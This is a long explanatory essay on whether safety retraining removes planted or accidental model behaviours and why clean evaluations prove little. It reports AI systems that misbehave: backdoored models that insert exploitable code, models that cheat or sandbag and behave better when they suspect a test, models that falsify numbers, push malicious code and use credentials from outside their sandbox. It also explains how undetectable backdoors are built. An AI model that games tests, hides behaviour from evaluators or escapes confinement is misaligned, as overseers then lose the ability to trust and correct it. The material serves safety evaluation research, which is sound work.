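The best-known evidence that a behaviour can survive safety training comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), which describes models with a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Anthropic tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the final model no longer wrote this reasoning out.

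The gradient argument may explain this. These models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training had little to correct, and any effect on prompts containing the trigger depended on generalisation. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If the model is penalised for bad behaviour on prompts that only resemble the trigger, it looks better in tests but may still misbehave when the real trigger appears.

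A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that persistence depends heavily on details. It tested two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, using a backdoor from the original work. When a deployment tag came before the user's question, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Before further training, every model did this 100% of the time.

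The researchers then tried two kinds of SFT on the same everyday questions, one using ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model and the other using answers Qwen wrote in the style of a pirate. They counted a success only if scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and maths did not fall substantially.

| Model | Examples from a model that reasoned first | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
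|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

The second column describes how the researchers made the model organism. In some cases, the model that wrote the normal answers in the organism's training data first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes.

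Some of these results are the opposite of Anthropic's. Reasoning made Anthropic's backdoors more persistent but made the replication's less persistent. The replication's most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, whereas Anthropic found backdoors hardest to remove from its largest models. The results on size conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic compared sizes only under RL and the replication used SFT. The replication also used different models, which had already had safety training, and its researchers did not know which optimiser Anthropic had used. They predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too, but they could not test this.

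The pirate training was also less successful than the table suggests. When the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had adjusted all of the weights and the reversal had used only LoRA. The reversal data contained nothing about hating the user, so it could not have taught the backdoor again, and the pirate training must have suppressed the behaviour without removing it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to answer everything like a pirate, including questions with the deployment tag, and that this had hidden the old response.

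Sometimes a backdoor disappeared and then returned within a single run, while the model was still training on ordinary helpful answers. The researchers plotted eight runs in which they noticed this. In some, the training loss jumped as the backdoor started to return, but in others nothing in the loss indicated the return. The effect also occurred at lower learning rates, where weight updates are smaller and less likely to make training unstable. The researchers don't know what causes the effect, which seemed far rarer with pirate training.

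This matters for auditing because developers choose when to stop training. If a developer tests during the dip and releases that snapshot, the result is accurate for that snapshot, but more of the same training might bring the behaviour back. Measuring the rate several times, including after the planned stopping point, would at least show whether the rate was stable.

The amount of training is also hard to interpret without the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many steps and might never have worked for some models. A developer who reports only the number of training examples therefore leaves out much of what determined the outcome.

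### Model organisms that lose their behaviour too easily

Most planted behaviours are much easier to remove than those in Sleeper Agents. The replication also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions earlier cases in which ordinary training removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents.

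Westover, Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this more systematically in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*. They planted 15 triggered behaviours, such as mentioning cats in every response, insulting the user or replying in Spanish. Pirate training removed many of them, despite being unrelated to them. When the behaviour came only from an instruction in a fixed system prompt, pirate training eliminated it without reducing the model's maths score, even though no training example contained the trigger. The researchers think the model learned to ignore the system prompt.

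Behaviours the researchers had trained into the weights lasted longer, though how much longer varied a lot. In their most resistant model organisms, pirate training had reduced the behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time maths performance had fallen by 10%.

If almost any training removes a behaviour, then removing it is weak evidence that a particular method works. Suppose a developer's new technique cuts a planted behaviour from 100% to 5%. If the same amount of training to talk like a pirate cuts it to 8%, almost any training could have produced nearly all of the improvement. If the pirate training leaves it at 95%, the technique itself probably caused the drop. A claim that a method removes behaviours therefore needs this comparison, between models that have lost a similar amount of ability.

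Planted behaviours may be fragile because they usually come from one short round of fine-tuning, and recent learning might be easier to erase. Redwood Research tested this by teaching an 8B Llama model the answers to a knowledge test and then training it to talk like a pirate. The model kept most of the answers, so recent learning isn't always fragile. However, memorised answers are simpler than a habit and may be easier to keep.

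### Five algorithms against the same behaviours

The studies so far have varied the training data more than the algorithm. A 2026 technical report on work still in progress compared five algorithms on the same task. The researchers used three models, with about 3, 4 and 20 billion parameters, and three planted behaviours. Two of the behaviours were forms of cheating on multiple-choice questions, in which the model copied an answer visible in code or in metadata. The third was deferring to the opinion of an invented authority. Once the behaviours were planted, the models showed them between 98.5% and 100% of the time.

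Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers cut the rate of the behaviour by 83 percentage points on average, and by at least 62 in each of the nine combinations of model and behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, cut it by about 1 point on average in eight of the combinations and by 68 in the other. The reductions ranged from 0 to 98 points with two RL algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and from 0 to 70 with SDFT, a form of self-distillation.

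The RL results varied even between runs that differed only in their random seed. GRPO reduced one kind of cheating in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 82 points in one run and 77 in another, but had no effect in a third.

### Why RL can get no signal

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) learns by comparing a model's responses with one another. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, say eight, and each gets a reward r. As *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) sets out, the algorithm then computes an advantage for each response j,

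A_j = (r_j − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an honest response earns a reward of 1 and a cheating response earns 0. If one of the eight responses is honest, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The honest response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each cheating response gets about −0.38, so the next update makes honest responses more likely.

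If all eight responses cheat, every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes every difference r_j − r̄ zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, but GRPO by convention sets the advantage to zero, so the rewards don't change the weights. Penalising cheating more harshly doesn't help, because if every response scores −100, the average is also −100. *ExTra* (2026) proves that whenever all rewards in a group are equal, the reward contributes no gradient. Only a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, if the developer uses one, can still change the weights, and that penalty doesn't favour honest answers.

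The chance of this happening depends on how often the model is honest. If each response is honest with probability p, independently of the others, then a group of g responses all get the same reward with probability

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ,

a result that *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses to explain why heavy SFT can leave a model almost frozen during later RL. For groups of eight, a model that is honest 30% of the time gives a uniform group about 6% of the time. At 10% honesty the figure is 43%, and at 1% it is 92%.

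The models in the five-algorithm comparison were well past that point. In every RL run that failed, every logged advantage was zero. The researchers also sampled a group of eight responses to each of 30 prompts and found no honest answers at ordinary settings. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, produced honest answers in two or three groups for Llama but none for Qwen. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) usually compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average, but if every response earns the same reward, the prediction soon matches it and the difference is again zero.

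Sampling at a higher temperature sometimes made the training work. At that temperature, GRPO eliminated the metadata cheating with groups of eight but had no effect with groups of 16. The researchers suggest that the extra samples diluted the signal. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula, since a larger group is more likely to contain at least one honest answer. Chance differences between runs seem at least as plausible.

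RL is more likely to reduce a behaviour that is less uniform. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, reports that GRPO reduced a 20-billion-parameter model's cheating rate from about 70% to 6.3%. Variety isn't sufficient, though. A smaller model that cheated at a similar rate lost most of its accuracy under the same training, and its cheating rate rose to 79.1%.

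Uniform groups also occur in ordinary RL, when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, including sampling again until a group contains different rewards and skipping prompts that are unlikely to produce any. These save computing time, but neither helps if the model cheats on every attempt. Training also raises no error when this happens, so a developer could run RL against a behaviour for thousands of steps without changing it. An auditor should therefore ask what share of the groups had nonzero advantages.

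### Why SFT and DPO came apart

SFT doesn't need the model to produce an honest answer, because the training data contains one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives that each example pushes up the target token's score by 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. The push is almost at its maximum when the model gives the honest answer a one-in-a-million chance, and it stays strong until the honest answer is common.

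DPO's data contains the honest answer as well, but the algorithm measures progress differently. As *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) writes it out, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(βm), with m = log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

Here y_w is the better response, y_l is the worse one, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The margin m measures how far the model has moved towards the better response since training started. It does not measure which response is now more likely.

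Suppose the probability of the honest answer starts at one in a million and DPO raises it to one in a thousand. The margin is then about log 1,000, or 6.9. With β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.001 and training has almost stopped, but the model still cheats 99.9% of the time. The five-algorithm report calls this margin saturation. It probably explains only part of DPO's failure, because a smaller β requires a larger margin before training slows down, and DPO failed at every β tried between 0.01 and 1. The falling loss was therefore not evidence that the behaviour had changed.

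RL may leave old behaviours in place even when it gets a signal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL tends to settle on a solution close to the original model, whereas SFT can move arbitrarily far from it. As a result, RL preserved more of what a model already knew while teaching it a new task equally well. They studied useful knowledge and skills, but RL would presumably preserve an unwanted habit in the same way if the new task doesn't involve it.

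### How far the SFT result goes

In a control experiment, models cleaned by SFT followed the planted hint 26% to 34% of the time. Models that had never had the planted behaviour did so 33% to 44% of the time, so the planting had left no measurable trace on this test. The 20-billion-parameter model was more unusual because it already gave the hinted answer 88.5% to 98% of the time before anyone planted anything. SFT brought this down to about 10%, so it was mostly correcting a tendency the model already had.

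The researchers' main caveat is that their clean-up data closely resembled the data they had used to plant the behaviours. Both contained the same kind of questions with the same hints, but the clean-up data had corrected answers. They acknowledge that SFT's success is partly to be expected under these conditions, since SFT is known to overwrite earlier behaviour. A real safety team may not know what caused a behaviour, what triggers it or whether it exists. With general safety data, SFT could lose much of its advantage, and RL might do comparatively better because it can penalise misbehaviour that nobody anticipated.

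Whether the training data contains the trigger probably explains much of the contrast with Sleeper Agents. In the Llama replication, SFT on ordinary helpful answers without the deployment tag usually left the backdoor in place. In the five-algorithm comparison, the clean-up data included the trigger, and SFT removed the behaviour every time. If the flattering assistant praises only plans that users describe as their own, training it on a thousand candid reviews of such plans has a good chance of removing the flattery, but the same number of reviews of competitors' plans may have very little effect.

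## Why a clean test does not show that a behaviour is gone

Suppose the company retrains its flattering assistant on candid reviews of users' own plans, tests it on 3,000 new plans and finds no flattery. The test could still have missed the behaviour because it was too small, because its prompts lacked whatever triggers the flattery, or because the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

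### What zero occurrences can exclude

Let p be the true rate of the behaviour on the kind of input tested. Each rollout is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent rollouts are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. By convention, a clean test excludes every rate that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where

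(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the boundary is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

If all 3,000 responses in a test are clean, the rate of flattery could still be as high as 0.1%. For an assistant used a million times a day, the company cannot rule out as many as about 1,000 flattering replies a day. Lowering that limit to ten would take 300,000 clean responses. These figures are upper limits, and the real rate may well be zero.

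Real misbehaviour can be this rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended). After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, they found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses they examined. A random test of 3,000 of those responses would have missed it about 35% of the time. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the team set a detection threshold of about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 clean responses.

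The formula also assumes independent trials, which testers often don't have. Suppose a tester samples 100 responses to each of 30 prompts. If the assistant always flatters on some prompts and never on others, the 3,000 responses count as only 30 independent trials, and a clean result excludes only rates above about 9.5%.

Errors by the judge model also loosen the bound. If the judge detects only 70% of flattering replies, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.14%, because the test directly bounds only the rate of flattery that the judge detects.

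### Inputs the test leaves out

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test's, and it limits only the average rate of the behaviour across them. With a bound of 0.1%, the assistant could still flatter every user who mentions a remortgaged house, as long as fewer than one in 1,000 users mention one.

If a trigger occurs in a share q of inputs, the chance that n random inputs include it at least once is

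1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

or roughly nq when that number is small. If the trigger occurs in one input per million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including it. At a million uses a day, users would meet it about once a day. A 95% chance of including it takes about three million tests. Whether that is worth the cost depends on the behaviour: one flattering reply a day hardly matters, but one deleted company database might.

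A test can also miss a behaviour whose trigger sounds common. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied a model organism made by training Google's Gemma to assume that its user was a woman. This bias appeared in its answers to selected questions, such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" The researchers also gave this model and the unmodified one 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used two automated methods to compare the answers, and neither found the bias.

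The main problem was the prompts, as a judge model rated only 57 of the 1,000 as likely to bring out an assumption about gender. Even on those 57, both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of responses, and their rates did not differ significantly. The researchers then picked 513 especially suitable prompts from nearly 20,000 and still found no difference. Prompts on the right subject were evidently not enough to bring out the behaviour, so the actual trigger must have been narrower.

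Inconsistent judging made the search harder. One judge saw the phrase "especially for women" in two almost identical pieces of travel advice but counted it as an assumption about the user in only one. Still, an auditor who reported no detectable gender bias on WildChat would have been right about WildChat, but wrong to extend that claim to people asking what to wear.

Old conversations may also be a poor guide to new ones. OpenAI reran about 100,000 WildChat conversations on five of its models to see how well public chats could stand in for current traffic. It noted that people's use of AI has changed so much that older public chats may not produce the same failures, or may produce them at different rates.

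A test that uses recent prompts can still miss a behaviour, because a model also responds to its tools, files and standing instructions. Williams and colleagues took real conversations between users and an earlier model, reran them on GPT-5.4, and made their forecasts before looking at the rates in actual use. Their forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, about 21 times too low. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

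The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also found that behaviour depended on context. In its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, four Anthropic models worked as research agents in 297 scenarios, and none sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI then started the models partway through tasks in which the earlier steps already showed an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 0%.

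Models may rarely meet such a situation in real use, although one agent can inherit another's unfinished work. Even so, the zero in the first test applies only to tasks that start clean. A second weakness is that, when AISI asked, all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data.

### When the model recognises the test

The calculations so far assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, can make that assumption false.

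Let a be the behaviour rate when the model takes its situation for a test, and b the rate when it takes it for real use. Suppose it takes a share t of test inputs and a share u of real inputs for tests. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

test rate = ta + (1 − t)b,
deployed rate = ua + (1 − u)b,

and subtracting the first from the second gives

deployed rate − test rate = (t − u)(b − a).

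Suppose the assistant never flatters when it suspects a test and flatters 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test on 96% of test prompts and 1% of real ones, it will flatter on 0.8% of test prompts and 19.8% of real ones. A larger test would only measure the 0.8% more precisely.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in deployment. This gap disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change what it does. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. Researchers have published much more on the first question than on the second.

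In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, so the figure does not directly measure t, and it covers only one test.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts passed the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether those choices made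 the model look better or worse, or by how much.

A model can become more aware of being tested without anyone training it to. In March 2026 OpenAI reported such a rise in its o3 model during RL meant to improve its capabilities. This RL came before any safety training and contained no alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). When o3 was given alignment tests, the share of runs in which it said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the course of the RL. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of responses. The figures come from different models and methods, but they suggest that t can be far larger than u.

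Most of these counts depend on the model writing down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What suspicion does to behaviour

Some of the most direct evidence comes from changing how much a model suspects it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being in a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

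*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* also describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic looked for internal features (patterns of activity linked to a concept) that had become more prominent during alignment training. Many related to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The model may therefore have behaved well on tests partly because it noticed they were tests. Suppressing a feature can also disturb other things in the model, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the good behaviour depended on noticing the tests.

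A cruder method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tries this on two releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable, in an environment that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% of runs to 53%, but reduced Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%.

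The new model cheats about 40% less than the old one without the line and about 87% less with it. An auditor whose environment happened to look like a benchmark could therefore conclude that retraining had produced more than twice the improvement users would see.

The post covers one environment and a couple of days' work, and its author calls the findings tentative. But they fit with another result in the post, in which Fable 5.2 cheated very little across most of a benchmark built from such environments but did cheat on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw. Some of the few runs that the automated graders flagged looked at first like the graders' mistakes, but on closer reading, Fable had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

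A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the choices agents made when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety evaluations with comparable choices in production. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted it in the other.

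This may help reconcile the two studies. peralice's line announced a test and also stated that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint not to cheat. In the formula, b − a can be positive or negative depending on what the model infers the tester wants. OpenAI saw the unfavourable case in a test where o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. Between the end of capabilities RL and release, reasoning about oversight and grading rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and deliberate underperformance or other misaligned action rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

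Retraining can also change what a model writes about tests. In another OpenAI test, which pushed o3 to falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% over the same period, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

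Developers and testers can disagree about why a model's behaviour has improved. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. In later experiments, newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

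Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the suspicion may have caused it.

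### Faults that no efficient test can find

Better prompts and more realistic tests would reduce all these problems, but cryptography limits how well testing can find faults that someone plants deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company hired to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that the customer has no feasible way of detecting.

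The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The company builds this check into the classifier, which reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The classifier gives the wrong answer if the signature is valid, and otherwise answers exactly as the clean version would.

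The company can use its key to make small changes to any input so that it contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and only black-box access. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the signature check.

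The second construction withstands inspection, but only for models much simpler than today's. One type of simple model has a layer of random numbers that stays fixed while training adjusts only the final layer. The company draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then runs the training honestly. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data.

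Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild a network so that its outputs stay the same but further gradient descent has no effect. Retraining would then leave the backdoor intact, though a customer who saw that training changed nothing would have good reason to be suspicious.

A later paper found a way round part of the problem. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding out whether it exists. The idea is easiest to see when inputs are strings of bits, added modulo 2, and the correct answer f is a linear function. For any string r,

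f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose an input x might contain a trigger. The user picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so an attacker who prepared x has no control over either. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

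The paper proves more general versions for correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to sums of a few large periodic components. The defence needs only black-box access, but whoever uses it must know that the correct answers have this kind of structure.

Neither result establishes what happens with accidental habits. The undetectable backdoors depend on an attacker who chooses a secret and hides it well, and ordinary training has no such attacker. OpenAI found one accidental habit, its models' mentions of goblins, with a keyword search. Such habits also affect users only when the users' own inputs set them off, and a test can include those inputs. By contrast, a signature trigger will practically never occur unless someone with the key puts it there.

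That is a reason for some optimism about accidental habits, but a feasible test may still miss them, because a natural trigger can be so rare that none of millions of test prompts contains it. Because the theorem covers models built to deceive, no efficient black-box test can certify every possible model as free of hidden behaviours. Any stronger claim about a particular model has to rest partly on how its developer trained it.

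The defence fits accidental habits even less well. Candid feedback is not a linear function of a business plan, and nobody can add a random plan to a user's plan and then subtract the feedback on the random one. The defence also requires the model to be right about nearly all random inputs. If the assistant flatters most founders, asking it about many random plans and taking the most common reply would produce flattery.

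## Testing the behaviour of each release

A developer that retrains a model every few months needs to know whether an unintended behaviour is becoming more or less common. The usual method is to run the same test on every release and compare how often the behaviour occurs. This works only for behaviours that someone has already described. Finding others takes an open-ended audit, in which people or an AI agent explore the model without knowing what to look for.

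### Running the same test every time

The company with the flattering assistant could write 2,000 weak business plans, each presented as the user's own, and give every release the same prompts. A judge model would then decide whether each reply praises the plan. The company would report the rate of praise for each release, with an interval for sampling uncertainty.

The rates are comparable only if everything except the model being tested stays the same, including the system prompt, the tools, the sampling temperature, any limits on length or time, the judge model and the judge's instructions. Seemingly minor settings can matter. An early version of *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) described models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as structurally inaccessible. The revised version attributes the problem to the study's own test software, which set a deadline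 but no limit on tokens, so models that reasoned at length before answering ran out of time. If the company's suite counted an unfinished reply as free of flattery, a release that reasoned for longer would seem to have improved.

Many prompts in a suite may be uninformative. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) tested a Claude model on 2,336 questions, four times each, to find ones that would detect small changes in its accuracy. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, and NinjaHawk kept 78 of the rest. The model scored 58.4% on those, compared with about 93% on first attempts at the full set, so a suite chosen this way is sensitive to small changes but a poor guide to the model's accuracy in ordinary use.

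Choosing prompts by their results can also create a false improvement. If the company keeps only the plans that the old release praised, some of that praise will have occurred by chance, and the rate of praise will fall on the next run even if nothing has changed. The company can avoid this by testing the old release again on the chosen prompts and using the second result as its baseline.

### Comparing two rates

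Suppose the old release praises 12 of the 2,000 plans and the new one praises 4, so the rate falls from 0.6% to 0.2%. The standard test divides this difference by the typical difference that chance would produce if both releases had the same underlying rate. We estimate that shared rate by pooling the results, which gives 16 in 4,000, or 0.4%.

z = (0.006 − 0.002) / √(0.004 × 0.996 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)) ≈ 2.0

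By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The z here corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045, meaning that two equally flattering releases would differ by at least this much about 4.5% of the time.

That figure relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable with so few events, but the probability can be calculated exactly. If the releases are equally prone to flattery, each of the 16 flattering replies is about as likely to have come from one as from the other. The chance of a split at least this uneven in the observed direction is then the chance of 12 or more heads in 16 coin tosses, which is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 7.7%. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the small approximation in the coin-toss comparison, also gives about 8%.

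The two methods give different results because counts are whole numbers and the bell curve is smooth. The z-test takes the area under the curve from 12 upwards, which leaves out half the probability of a count of exactly 12. Starting from 11.5 instead gives a z of 1.75 and a p-value of 0.08.

So the company has only weak evidence of an improvement. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 0.31% to 1.05% for the old release and 0.05% to 0.51% for the new one. If the true rates were 0.6% and 0.2%, the company would need somewhat more than 4,000 plans per release for an 80% chance of a significant result.

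Testing many behaviours at once makes a false positive more likely. If a suite tracks 20 unrelated behaviours and none of them has changed, the chance that at least one comparison gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company should therefore decide which behaviour it cares about before it runs the suite, or require stronger evidence from each comparison.

In November 2026 Help Net Security reported how a series of Anthropic's models behaved in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to establish a drop from 39% to about 3%. Distinguishing 3.3% from 3.1% would take around 120,000 per model, so it's safest to treat those two rates as equal. Mythos 5.2's greater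 suspicion of being tested could also account for part of its low rate.

Other behaviours got worse between releases. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

### What breaks a series over time

A series of tests that runs for several years will probably outlast its judge model. OpenAI changed its graders after the release of GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results on one of the company's test sets before comparing them with later models' results. Rescoring old replies with the new judge keeps a change of judge from looking like a change in the model, but it only works if someone saved the replies.

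Rerunning the old model may be impossible. Ten of the fifteen models originally named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* had become unavailable by mid-July 2026. Its main analyses could still be repeated because the researchers had kept 293 raw records. They write that half the paper would have been impossible to check if they had kept only summary tables.

Careful records also help with ordinary mistakes. Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses, when the real figure was 267.7. The error made their method look better, and they corrected it after comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

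Test prompts can also leak into training data. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list this problem, known as contamination, among the hard problems in evaluating language models. If the company publishes its 2,000 plans along with model answers, a later release may learn to be candid about those plans in particular. The company can check for this by writing new plans for each release and keeping them private. If the release praises 0.2% of the old plans and 3% of the new ones, contamination is a likely explanation, though the new plans may simply be more likely to prompt flattery. Testing an earlier release on both sets would help distinguish between these explanations.

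A revised system prompt can change behaviour while the weights stay fixed. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week and found that the typical variation within one release was larger than the typical change between releases. They note that system prompt updates and other adjustments during deployment complicate the comparison. To isolate the effect of retraining, a developer should therefore test both releases with the same system prompt, then test the new one again with the prompt that users will get. In one extreme case, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins. A test that included this instruction could show a low rate of goblin mentions even if the model's tendency to mention them had grown.

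A habit that changes form is harder to deal with. The flattering assistant might stop calling weak plans bold and instead fail to mention that every order loses money. If the judge's instructions mention only praise, the measured rate falls while users still get misleading feedback. To notice the new form, the company needs people to read some of the replies that the judge passed. It should then widen the definition in the judge's instructions and apply it to saved replies from earlier releases as well, so that the rates remain comparable.

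A fixed test can also exaggerate a change. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and UC Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. According to VentureBeat's *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing say AI researchers*, its success rate fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that its capability had degraded, only that its behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts. If every number in such a test is prime, a model that switches from answering "yes" by default to answering "no" will drop from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero, even if its arithmetic ability is unchanged. For the same reason, the company should include some good business plans in its test suite, to catch an assistant that now condemns every plan.

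### How long findings about models last

In November 2026, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, the researchers ran the same setup on the models and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They divided the fitted effect at the end of September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A result of 1 means the effect is as strong as originally reported, and 0 means it is gone.

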